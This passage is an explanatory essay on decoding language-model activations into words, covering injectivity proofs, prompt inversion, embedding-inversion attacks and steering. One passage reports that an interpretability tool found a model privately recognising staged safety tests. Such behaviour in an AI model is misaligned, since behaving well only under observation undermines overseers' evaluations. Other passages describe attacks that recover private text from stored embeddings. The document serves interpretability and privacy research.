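# Can the internal representations of language models always be decoded into natural-language propositions?

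## What does it mean to put a model's internal state into words?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. It does this through arithmetic on long lists of numbers called vectors. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain in human terms how such programs reach their output, would like to translate these vectors into ordinary sentences. Whether they can always do so depends a good deal on what counts as a translation, because "decoding" can refer to several different tasks.

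### From words to numbers and back

A good model continues the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The sizes in the following walk-through are for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two freely downloadable models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, using a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Each token has an entry number, and anyone with the vocabulary list can turn these numbers back into text. The model then looks up each token's vector, a row of 2,880 numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. A token has the same vector wherever it occurs, so the vector for "webs" doesn't yet contain any information about spinning or legs.

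The vectors then pass through 36 layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two additions. An attention block gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the current vector. A feedforward block then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds its own result. The vector at one token position after one layer is called an activation, or internal state. If each of the eleven words is one token, the sentence produces 11 × 36 = 396 activations, about 1.1 million numbers in all. Because attention doesn't use later positions, the activations at "legs" cannot depend on "webs", and only those at the last word, "is", can depend on the whole sentence.

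After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at "is" by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score for each of the 201,088 tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program picks a token of text, such as "8". The probabilities also form a vector, but each entry corresponds to a particular token. The 2,880 numbers in an intermediate activation have no such labels, which makes them hard to put into words.

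The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, "8". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers looked for it in the model's intermediate activations. They scored each token in the vocabulary by how much an activation disposes the model, on average across many contexts, to produce that token now or later. At the middle layers, "spider" scored near the top. When they replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the "ant" component and let the computation continue, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had found the same pattern in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but it answered "Sacramento" when they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California.

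A vector can hold information that the model uses but never writes down, which is the main reason people want translations. Before a release, developers put a model into staged situations where it has the chance to do harm, and a model that recognises the staging may behave well for that reason alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a tool that writes English descriptions of activations found signs of such recognition 16% of the time in a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model's output never mentioned it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26%, against less than 1% in ordinary use. These figures can't be checked directly, because there is no independent record of what the model took the situation to be. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised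 Explanations of LLM Activations*, checked them indirectly by rewriting the tests to look more realistic. The rate fell, as it should if the descriptions reflect real recognition.

### Sentences, propositions and attitudes

The sentence "The model believes that this is a test" attributes more than words to the model: it attributes a proposition (that this is a test) and a stance towards it (belief).

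A declarative sentence is a string of words that expresses a proposition, which is true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as when a German speaker utters "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker utters "Snow is white" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Structured Propositions*, 1997). The same sentence can also express different propositions. When John and Mary both utter "I am hungry", John says that John is hungry and Mary says that Mary is, and one proposition may be true while the other is false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Indexicals*). Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a proposition is, but a working definition from another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that propositions are the things that different people can believe or doubt in common, and the primary bearers of truth and falsity.

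The hunger example also applies to machine translations of activations. In one of Anthropic's staged tests, the translation tool produced the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". "Me" could refer to the model under test, the assistant character whose lines that model is writing, or even the tool itself, which is a modified copy of the model. Each reading gives a different proposition, and we can't tell from the words alone which one the activation supports.

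A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. I can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or give rain a credence (a degree of belief) of one in four. Philosophers often sort attitudes by their direction of fit, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains. A belief is supposed to match the world and is false if it doesn't, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire, and the desire is unsatisfied if it doesn't.

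The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the study of AI systems must identify both the propositions a system represents and its attitudes toward them. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system with *kill* and *humans* both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters because a system may represent that banks often deny loans to some group either as a fact about the world or as a goal. For readers reluctant to attribute beliefs and desires to machines, Chalmers offers less demanding notions that apply even to a thermostat, which represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

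By this standard, the "spider" readout falls short because a single word is neither true nor false. The readout fits with the model having inferred that the animal is a spider, which is surely the natural reading here, but it would fit just as well with the model having ruled spiders out. The swap to "ant" is better evidence because it shows how the model uses the concept.

Even a perfect translation of every activation for our sentence would leave out nearly everything the model "knows". Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the active ones would be in the activations and the standing ones in the weights, the fixed numbers that training produced.

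### Injective and surjective

For a given layer, the embedding map E is the function that takes a text to the model's activation vector at the last token. E runs the model on the whole text, unlike the embedding matrix, which only looks up vectors for single tokens. A decoder D is a function that takes a vector and returns a text.

Now shrink everything. Suppose there are only three sentences, and that E sends each one to a point in the plane:

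| Sentence | Point |
|---|---|
| Snow is white | (1, 0) |
| Schnee ist weiss | (1, 1) |
| Grass is green | (0, 2) |

This E is injective, meaning it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Only "Schnee ist weiss" produces (1, 1), so a decoder given (1, 1) can recover the sentence with certainty. If E had sent both snow sentences to (1, 0), it would not be injective, and a decoder given (1, 0) could not reliably recover the language of the input.

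E is not surjective, meaning that its outputs don't cover every point of the target space. Three sentences can cover at most three points of the plane. If we give the decoder the point (5, 5), it has to return something, say "Grass is green". But E maps "Grass is green" to (0, 2), so encoding the decoder's output doesn't recover the original vector.

The general facts take a line each:

- To get every text back, D must satisfy D(E(s)) = s for every text s. This requires E to be injective: if E(s) = E(t), then D receives the same vector both times and returns the same text both times, so s = t.
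- To get every vector back, D must satisfy E(D(v)) = v for every vector v. This requires E to be surjective, because the equation exhibits each v as the output of E on some text, namely D(v).

The converses also hold. If E is injective, some D recovers every text, and if E is surjective, some D recovers every vector. But that decoder may be very hard to find or run. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), where the decoder gets the activations from all positions, injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, and the difficulty is in computing it.

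A model can meet one of these demands and fail the other, as the toy map does. Neither demand is about propositions. If E had given the two snow sentences the same output, a decoder could have recovered the proposition they share but could not have told which sentence was the input. A model that receives only the words "I am hungry" computes the same vector whether John or Mary typed them, so a decoder can recover the sentence perfectly but not the proposition, because it can't tell who is hungry.

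### Four things "decoding" can mean

Suppose someone extracts the middle-layer activation at "is" and asks for a description of it in words. At least four outputs could count as a success. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of decoding | What counts as success | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the input | The text is exactly what the model read | "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" |
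| Reporting a chosen property | The answer to a question fixed in advance is right | "Is an animal under discussion? Yes." |
| Describing the state for reconstruction | Another program can approximately rebuild the vector from the text | "Trivia sentence about a spider's legs, about to end in a small number" |
| Stating the content | The sentence gives the proposition that the state represents, and ideally the attitude | "The model takes it that the animal is a spider" |

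Injectivity matters for recovering a model's input, because it means that different texts produce different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that standard models are injective with probability one, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations at all positions of a layer. The algorithm works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activation. It recovers only the input text, so if a prompt mentions an animal that spins webs and the model infers "spider", that word won't appear in the result.

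To report a property, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from the model's activations. A probe can be very accurate, but somebody has to think of the property first. For example, a probe trained to detect whether a text mentions animals won't show whether the model represents the text as a likely test.

The natural language autoencoder, the tool behind the test-awareness figures above, is designed for reconstruction. It consists of two language models, a verbaliser that turns an activation into a written description and a reconstructor that produces an estimate of the original activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the pair to make the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector small. The reconstructor has to learn its own map from descriptions to the states they describe, rather than use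 the embedding map E, because running the original model on the description would give its state when it reads *about* a spider question, which need not resemble its state when it reads the question itself.

Chalmers wants to state the content of a model's internal state. He proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal, which means keeping a running record of a system's most relevant propositional attitudes.

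These are easy to confuse, but a result about one doesn't carry over to the others. Running the model on the recovered input reproduces the activation exactly, but the reader still has to guess how the model interpreted the words. "The animal is a spider" might state the activation's content correctly and still be useless for reconstructing it, because countless activations could share that content.

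### Why the list of numerals doesn't count

An internal state can always be trivially decoded by listing its coordinates in a sentence such as "The first coordinate is 0.127, the second coordinate is −1.904", and so on to the 2,880th. The sentence is finite because computers store each number to a finite precision. It is grammatical English, it expresses a true proposition, and anyone can rebuild the vector from it exactly. But it adds no information to the vector, and it no more translates the vector than a list of the positions of every speck of ink on a page of Russian translates the page.

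A length limit rules out describing an activation by listing its coordinates. At five words per coordinate, the list runs to 14,400 words for a single activation, whereas a natural language autoencoder writes a few hundred tokens. But someone could still draw up a codebook that pairs each activation in some collection with a short, arbitrary sentence, such as "The weather in Lisbon was fine." Anyone with the codebook could reconstruct the activations exactly, but the sentences would still be uninformative. Someone could also coin a word and define it as whatever a given vector represents. A description must therefore also use words that readers already understand, in their ordinary meanings, and must not recite coordinates.

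Trained systems could end up using a codebook, because the reconstruction objective doesn't require the two models to communicate in meaningful English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information was in the meaning of the text. This test would not catch the list of numerals, though, because translation into French would leave it unchanged.

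How tightly to limit a description's length and vocabulary is a matter of judgement. A vocabulary of ten words would make almost every state undecodable, for reasons unrelated to language models. A paragraph or so of ordinary prose, with technical terms where a specialist would use them, seems a fair allowance. Even 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 201,088 allow about 10^530 different texts, most of them gibberish. That number is still finite, and with trivial answers ruled out, some states could have no adequate description.

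## Do different texts always produce different internal states?

A collision occurs when two texts produce exactly the same internal state in a model. No decoder could then determine from that state which text the model had been given. Several operations inside a language model discard information, which might suggest that collisions are inevitable.

### Operations that lose information

Averaging word vectors is the simplest example of how different texts can produce the same embedding. Suppose each word has a fixed vector of two numbers: (3, 0) for "dog", (0, 3) for "bites" and (3, 6) for "man". The vectors for "dog bites man" add up to (6, 9), and dividing by three gives the sentence's embedding, (2, 3). "Man bites dog" has the same three vectors in a different order, so its embedding is also (2, 3). Even if a decoder recovered all three words from (2, 3), it couldn't determine who bit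 whom.

Language models also normalise their vectors between steps. A common method, layer normalisation, subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate and divides the result by their standard deviation. It turns both (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Some models apply ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. Jack Morris, who works on recovering text from vectors, concluded in The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* that a typical embedding model with many such layers can't retain all the information in its input. Finally, the computer rounds every result, so two numbers that differ only in a late digit can become equal.

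Layer normalisation gives the same output for some different vectors, such as (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13), but it makes two texts collide only if they produce such a pair at the same point in the computation. Similarly, squaring sends both 2 and −2 to 4 but never gives the same result for two different positive numbers. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, so it can read only finitely many texts, and their vectors could all be different points in a continuous space.

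A transformer, the standard design for language models, can also preserve word order. In the averaging example, "man" had the same vector in both sentences. After a single layer of attention in a transformer, the vector for "man" in "dog bites man" depends on "dog" and "bites", whereas in "man bites dog" it depends on neither, because "man" comes first.

### Why collisions have probability zero

To prove that standard models are injective, Nikolaou and colleagues hold the texts fixed and vary the model. Take two different texts s and t, and let θ stand for all of the model's parameters (its weights). Write r(s; θ) for the activation at the last token of s in the last layer. The squared distance between the two activations is

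h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(t; θ)‖²

and the texts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. So how common are parameter settings that make h zero?

The proof first shows that h is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a power series. Polynomials, exponentials and square roots of positive numbers all have this property. Adding, multiplying or chaining such functions preserves it, as does dividing by one that is never zero. A transformer consists entirely of such steps, provided the functions in its layers are real-analytic.

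A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. A model with two parameters, a and b, might have the state ab after reading text s and a + b after reading text t. The two texts produce the same state when ab = a + b, for instance at a = b = 2. These settings form a curve in the plane, which has no area, so someone who picks a and b at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of hitting one.

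We can show that h is not zero everywhere by finding one parameter setting that gives the two texts different internal states. If the texts end in different tokens, we can give those tokens different vectors and switch off all the layers, so that the last token's vector passes through unchanged. If the texts have different lengths, we can switch off the layers and give their last positions different position vectors. If they differ only at an earlier position, we can set one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions) to copy information from the first difference to the last position.

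This result covers one pair of texts. Because there are only finitely many pairs, the parameter settings that give any of them identical internal states still have zero total volume. A randomly initialised model therefore has probability zero of starting at one of these settings.

The probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps. Each step of gradient descent replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error on the training data and η is the step size. If this map flattened a region with volume onto the colliding set, a model could land there with positive probability. The map's Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it locally stretches or shrinks volume, shows whether that happens. The determinant is also real-analytic, and Nikolaou and colleagues calculate that it is positive when all parameters are zero, so it can be zero only on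 a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, the update bends and stretches space without flattening it. The same argument covers each later step.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- Parameters and activations are real numbers with unlimited precision.
- The initial parameters come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- The vocabulary and the maximum text length are finite.
- Training consists of finitely many gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.
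- The functions inside the feedforward blocks are real-analytic. ReLU has a kink at zero and doesn't qualify, but all 18 recent models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use functions that do.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to other smooth training methods, such as the popular optimiser Adam. The extension doesn't cover clipping (capping large gradients or weights) or updates in low-precision arithmetic. Both are common in practice, so the theorem describes an idealised version of most real training runs.

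von Strauss also treats every layer separately. For each one, either some pair of texts collides whatever the parameters are, or almost no parameter setting produces any collision. The vectors that enter the first layer show how the bad case can arise. In a model that doesn't add position vectors at that stage, the vector at the last token comes straight from the embedding matrix, and every text that ends in "is" shares it.

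### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They sampled 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, and compared the last-token activations of every pair (about 5 billion). They counted two activations as colliding if the distance between them was below 10⁻⁶, and found no such pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

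To search harder for two texts with identical activations, the researchers took the ten texts whose activations were closest together and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. They compared more than 343 billion pairs per model in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B and again found no identical activations. In two larger models, most of the nearest neighbours they inspected were snippets of code that differed only in the number of line breaks at the end.

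These tests are good evidence that collisions are at least very rare among ordinary short texts. They can't show much more, because there are so many possible texts. For Gemma3-1B, there are 34 billion pairs of one-token texts alone.

Some different texts produce almost the same internal state. *TIDE* (2026) measured a Llama model with about a billion parameters on pairs of tokens, such as "their" and "there" or two different numbers, placed in the same template sentences. For numbers, the activations stayed close together even in the final layer. *TIDE* explains that rare tokens get too little training, so their vectors stay small and noisy, and two such tokens in similar contexts then produce almost the same state. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that the states differ but not that the difference is large enough to be useful. *TIDE* argues that a feedforward block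 can't separate such a pair without becoming unstable on other inputs.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

SIPIT, an algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built on their theorem, recovers a text from one layer's activations. It can work from left to right, one token at a time, because no activation depends on later tokens. Given the eleven activations for "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it first finds that "The" reproduces the first activation, then that "The number" reproduces the second, and so on to the end.

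In the worst case, SIPIT tries every token in the vocabulary at every position, which for gpt-oss-120b would mean 11 × 201,088, or about 2.2 million, trials. To speed up the search, it uses the gradient to adjust a vector for the unknown token towards one that would produce the observed activation, and tries tokens with nearby vectors first. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position.

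SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts on GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds each. Trying candidate tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt. SIPIT can still recover a prompt from noisy activations, as long as the error in each activation is less than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidate tokens at that position.

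SIPIT needs the activations at every position. With only the activation at "is", the theorem still guarantees that only one text fits, but the algorithm can't confirm "The" before guessing the rest. A brute-force search would have to cover 201,088¹¹, or about 10⁵⁸, texts of that length. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. SIPIT also assumes that some text produced the activations, which may not be true if someone has edited them, for example by adding a steering vector to change the model's behaviour.

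### How far apart the states are

A decoder that works with rounded or noisy numbers needs states to be some distance apart, not just different. von Strauss calls the smallest distance between the states of any two texts in a set their margin, m. If rounding or noise moves each state by less than m/2, no two can coincide, because even the closest pair starts m apart.

If we round, or quantise, every coordinate to the nearest multiple of a step δ, each coordinate moves by at most δ/2, so a vector with d coordinates moves by at most √d · δ/2. No collision can occur if this distance is less than m/2, which means δ < m/√d. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has d = 4,096, this condition becomes δ < m/64.

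von Strauss then drew on a pool of 100,000 texts to test Llama-3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. There were no collisions in what the paper calls full precision, which here means a 16-bit format, and none after rounding the activations to 8 bits. At 4 bits, which leaves 16 levels per coordinate, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

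The 4-bit result probably overstates the danger of collisions, because the rounding was crude. It used one step size for a whole layer, set by the layer's largest value, so a few extreme coordinates made the grid coarse for all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the *weights* to 4 bits, but that is a much milder intervention. It produces a slightly different model whose activations still have fine resolution, whereas rounding the activations directly erases small differences between states.

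Longer texts might be harder to tell apart, so von Strauss varied the length from 16 to 512 tokens. The margins stayed roughly stable relative to the average size of the vectors. Von Strauss also divided the distance between two states by the number of positions at which their texts differ. For the worst 1% of pairs, this separation per changed token shrank as texts got longer, especially in the larger models.

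Part of that decline must come from the larger divisor. The pairs were random, and two unrelated texts of 512 tokens differ at nearly every position, so the divisor is about 32 times as large as for texts of 16 tokens. The ratio would fall even if the states stayed equally far apart. A more direct test would be to change a single early token in a long text and measure how far the last state moves.

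### The counting limit

However well a model separates its states, a computer can store only so many of them. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, so it has at most 2^65,536, or about 10^19,728, possible values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000ⁿ texts of n tokens. The texts outnumber the states when

50,000ⁿ > 2^65,536, or n > 65,536 / log₂ 50,000 ≈ 65,536 / 15.61 ≈ 4,198.

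Therefore, at least two strings of 4,199 tokens must share a state, whatever the parameters are. For gpt-oss-120b, which has fewer coordinates and a larger vocabulary, the limit at 16 bits is about 2,600 tokens. A 16-bit number can hold about one token, so a single state can identify texts of roughly as many tokens as it has coordinates.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, apply similar counting to the texts that a model can write. They show that a model can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) prompts of m tokens, where d is the number of coordinates per vector, r is an upper limit on the size of the vectors and ε is the smallest difference that the arithmetic can resolve. The same bound limits how many different outputs the model can produce if it always picks the most likely next token. They use this bound to explain why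 models copy text almost perfectly up to some length and then fail abruptly.

The prompt length m appears in the exponent because the bound counts the vectors at all positions. The counting limit does not restrict SIPIT, because SIPIT also receives a vector for every token. The limit only affects decoders that work from a single state.

The count doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, because the theorem concerns real numbers. A real number has infinitely many digits, so even one coordinate could have a different value for each text in any finite collection. Measure zero doesn't carry over to computers either, because stored parameters can take only finitely many values. A single setting can therefore have a positive probability, including one that causes collisions.

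So on a real computer, different texts do not always produce different states. But the collisions that the counting argument guarantees may never matter in practice. Nearly all strings of 4,199 tokens are gibberish, and the argument doesn't identify a single colliding pair. If the states were spread evenly over all the available values, we would need about 2^32,768 texts before a collision became likely. We should therefore expect to find none in billions of comparisons, even though collisions exist.

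### Recovering text from sentence embeddings

Before SIPIT, researchers had mostly tried to recover text from sentence embeddings, the vectors that search systems store to find documents with similar meanings. This is harder in one respect, because the decoder gets only one vector for the whole text. Many companies had assumed that these vectors were unreadable and therefore safe to store.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) undermined that assumption with a method called vec2text. Morris, one of its developers, explains in The Gradient that the team worked with texts of 32 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers at 32 bits each. Each embedding therefore had 24,576 bits, and each text needed only about 500, so the embeddings had enough capacity to store the texts.

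The team first trained a model to turn an embedding directly into text. It usually got the topic and some of the words right, but almost never the exact text. The embeddings of its guesses were close to the original embeddings but not equal to them, and the difference contained information about what was wrong. The team therefore trained a corrector, which takes the target embedding, the current guess and the guess's embedding, and writes a better guess. After 50 rounds of correction and a few refinements to the search, vec2text recovered 92% of the texts exactly.

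This is consistent with the "dog bites man" example. These embeddings are averages too, but the model averages the token vectors after its layers have mixed context into them. The two sentences then no longer contribute the same three vectors, so their averages can differ.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two later attacks that need less preparation. ALGEN (2025) uses a small number of leaked vectors to learn a linear map from the victim's embedding space to the attacker's own, which already has a text generator. Zero2Text (2026) needs no training in advance. A language model generates sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings best match the target.

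The problem persists with newer embedding models. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained vec2text for two commercial models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing, but only 24.5% of general instructions. The health questions may have been easier because many follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". Both rates are well below the original 92%, but Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and allowed only five rounds of correction. The failures also don't show that different texts produced the same embedding, because the decoder may have missed information that was there.

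### Why recovering the prompt is not interpreting the state

Recovering the prompt doesn't show how the model interpreted it, and is possible even if the model understands nothing. The injectivity theorem holds for a model with random parameters, before any training. SIPIT also works on meaningless text. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on random strings of 100 tokens in GPT-2, it recovered them as accurately as ordinary sentences, and somewhat faster.

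The sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" can mean that the chicken is about to eat or that someone can now eat it. A model may well have settled on one of these readings, but SIPIT would return only the sentence, which is still ambiguous.

Recovery also depends on details that may not affect what the model does next. In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was "dog" every time, yet the last-token states were all distinct. An inverter needs these differences to recover the passage, but someone predicting the next word can ignore them.

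Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, compared the directions in which the states of different prompts differ with those in which a small nudge changes the model's prediction most. On a scale where 1 means that the two patterns are the same, five models scored between 0.33 and 0.77, so the overlap is only partial. However, sensitivity to small nudges is an imperfect guide to what a model uses. When Bell removed the 128 most sensitive directions from the middle layer of Mistral-7B, the model's predictions hardly changed.

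Nikolaou and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from injectivity that if a probe fails to find something about the input, missing information can't be the reason. This is right in principle, but injectivity also makes a probe's success harder to interpret. If a state determines the text, then anything that follows from the text can be worked out from the state, whether or not the model ever computed it. This includes "spider" in our example, the number of vowels in the prompt, and the prompt's French translation. A powerful enough decoder could recover the text and do the reasoning itself, which is a serious worry when the decoder is a language model that answers questions about activations.

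Injectivity separates even texts that express the same proposition. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different strings, so by the theorem they produce different vectors, as do "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog". Tests of inversion reward a decoder for preserving such differences. Elaasar and Lopes had a language model paraphrase 800 instructions, then embedded and inverted the paraphrases. A decoder that returned the original instruction instead of the paraphrase would have got the meaning right but failed to match exactly. A decoder of propositions has to give the same answer for many different vectors instead.

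## Is there a text for every possible internal state?

Injectivity means that a state comes from at most one text, but it doesn't guarantee that such a text exists. Suppose someone gives us 2,880 numbers and asks what text gpt-oss-120b had read when one of its activations took those values. There is such a text if the numbers come from an ordinary run of the model, but almost certainly not if someone made them up or edited them. Even if no text produces a state, words might still be able to describe it.

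### More vectors than texts

A state is prompt-reachable if some text, run normally through the model, produces it. A model can take only finitely many texts as input, and each one produces a single state at its last token in a given layer. Counting earlier positions adds no new states, because the model computes the same state for a text that ends there. A finite set of points has no volume in a space of 2,880 dimensions, so a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being prompt-reachable.

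On a computer, there can be more texts than possible internal states. For example, strings of more than about 2,600 tokens outnumber the possible 16-bit states of gpt-oss-120b. If a model accepts texts that long, counting alone doesn't prove that any state is unreachable, and we also need to know which states the texts produce.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves a bound on how far a model's blocks can move a vector. In the usual design, each block works on a normalised copy of the vector and adds its result to the original. Normalised vectors have limited length, so the amount a block can add is limited too. Together, the blocks move a vector by at most some fixed distance C, however long the text is. Each position starts from one of 201,088 token vectors, so every reachable state lies within C of one of them. A vector much further than C from all of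 them has no reachable state near it, even with rounding.

### Steered states

Researchers often edit activations by adding a steering vector. They usually compute this vector by averaging the activations for texts that show some trait and subtracting the average for texts that don't.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask whether any text could produce the internal states that result from steering. They prove three theorems, each holding with probability one under the idealised assumptions of the injectivity theorem.

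The first theorem covers a steering vector chosen at random. For a given model and text, only finitely many vectors move the text's state to the state of another text, and a random choice misses all of them.

The second theorem covers the difference of averages, which is harder because the vector comes from the same model as the states. With only one text in each set, the steering vector would be the difference between two reachable states, and adding it to one would give the other. The theorem therefore requires at least two texts in each set. It also assumes that the texts vary in length and that those in a set never all have the same token at the same position.

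The proof follows the pattern of the injectivity proof. Let r be the state of one text, r′ the state of another, v the steering vector and θ the model's parameters, and define

g(θ) = ‖r′(θ) − r(θ) − v(θ)‖²

The steered state equals r′ exactly when g is zero. Since v is a finite sum of activations, g is real-analytic, so the proof again needs only one parameter setting where g is positive.

Suppose the first text has five tokens and the second has eight. Suppose also that all the layers are switched off and every token vector is zero, so that a state depends only on the length of the text. Let the state be P₅ for five tokens, P₈ for eight and zero for any other length, where P₅ and P₈ point in different directions. The steering vector is then aP₈ + bP₅, where a is the share of eight-token texts in the first set minus their share in the second, and b is the same difference for five-token texts.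 A collision requires P₈ = P₅ + aP₈ + bP₅, so a = 1 and b = −1. Every text in the first set would then need eight tokens and every text in the second would need five. The assumption about lengths rules this out. Mishra and colleagues give similar constructions for texts of equal length.

The third theorem covers the case where someone deliberately chooses v = r′ − r. The steered state then equals r′ at that position, but the two sequences of states differ at the next token. For example, if the states were single numbers, one text might produce 2 and then 5, and the other 3 and then 9. Adding 1 to the first text's states gives 3 and then 6, which matches the second text only at the first position.

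These results concern exact equality, so they hold even for a steering vector a billionth as long, whose effect nobody would notice. They don't establish whether some text produces nearly the same state, which is what we would like to know.

### Does any text come close?

Mishra and colleagues looked for such texts in three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used two steering vectors, one that affects whether the model declines a request and one that gives it a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each.

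They first ran SIPIT, the algorithm that recovers a prompt token by token. On unsteered activations, the correct token at each position gave a distance of about zero. On steered activations, the distance was well above zero for every token in the vocabulary, and the search failed at the first position for every model and prompt. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering. Running that prompt produced the unsteered behaviour. Steering seems to push a state away from its own prompt without bringing it near any other prompt of the same length.

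The researchers tried longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the question. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model's answers began to resemble the steered ones, but its activations moved further from the steered activations. They had been closest with no examples. When the researchers told the model to copy a steered answer, it did so word for word, but the activations still didn't match. The same output can therefore come from quite different states.

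These experiments included very few of the possible prompts, so they are weak evidence that no prompt comes close. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can come. Their theorems also don't cover rounded arithmetic, although a 4-bit version of the Llama model gave similar results.

### Why other networks can reach every output

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that the standard transformer block is surjective, and so is any stack of such blocks. The function x + sin x shows why this result and the previous one can both be true, even though they sound like opposites. Because sin x stays between −1 and 1, x + sin x takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values. It is also continuous, so it takes every real value. For instance, it equals 5 somewhere between x = 4 and x = 6.

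If the inputs must be whole numbers, the function never gives 5. At x = 4, 5 and 6, it gives about 3.24, 4.04 and 5.72.

A transformer block has the form x + f(LN(x)), where LN is the normalisation step and f is the rest of the block. Because normalised vectors have limited length and f is continuous, the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some bound M. To reach a target y, we need an x that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side never has length greater than ‖y‖ + M, so it maps the ball of that radius into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves some point where it is, and that point is the x we need. The block is therefore surjective, meaning that it can produce every y. This can fail without normalisation and the added copy of x. Jiang and Haghtalab show that plain softmax attention and plain two-layer feedforward networks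 are not surjective for a sizeable share of parameter settings.

The theorem allows any vectors as inputs, but a text can supply only vectors from the embedding matrix, which are like the whole numbers in the example. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that their results don't apply directly to prompts. They tested the theorem on GPT-2 with 45 target outputs, including sentences from 2025 newspaper articles and strings of random words. For each target, gradient descent found input vectors that produced it, taking about ten seconds per token.

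### Producing a state and describing it

A model's state might have an accurate description even if no text produces that state. For example, a chess position with nine white pawns can't arise in a legal game, but "White has nine pawns" still describes it. The equation E(D(v)) = v requires a text that reproduces v when the model reads it, but a text can describe v without reproducing it.

Since at least 2020, researchers have been decoding vectors that didn't come from encoding a sentence. In *Vec2Sent*, Kerscher and Eger (2020) trained a decoder to turn sentence embeddings back into sentences. They then gave it the vector for "he visits italy" minus the one for "he eats pizza" plus the one for "she drinks wine". With one embedding model, the decoder returned "she visits italy", which is the natural answer if the arithmetic replaces "he" with "she". With other embedding models, it returned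 "she visits france", "she travels spain" and, for simple word averages, "rate is".

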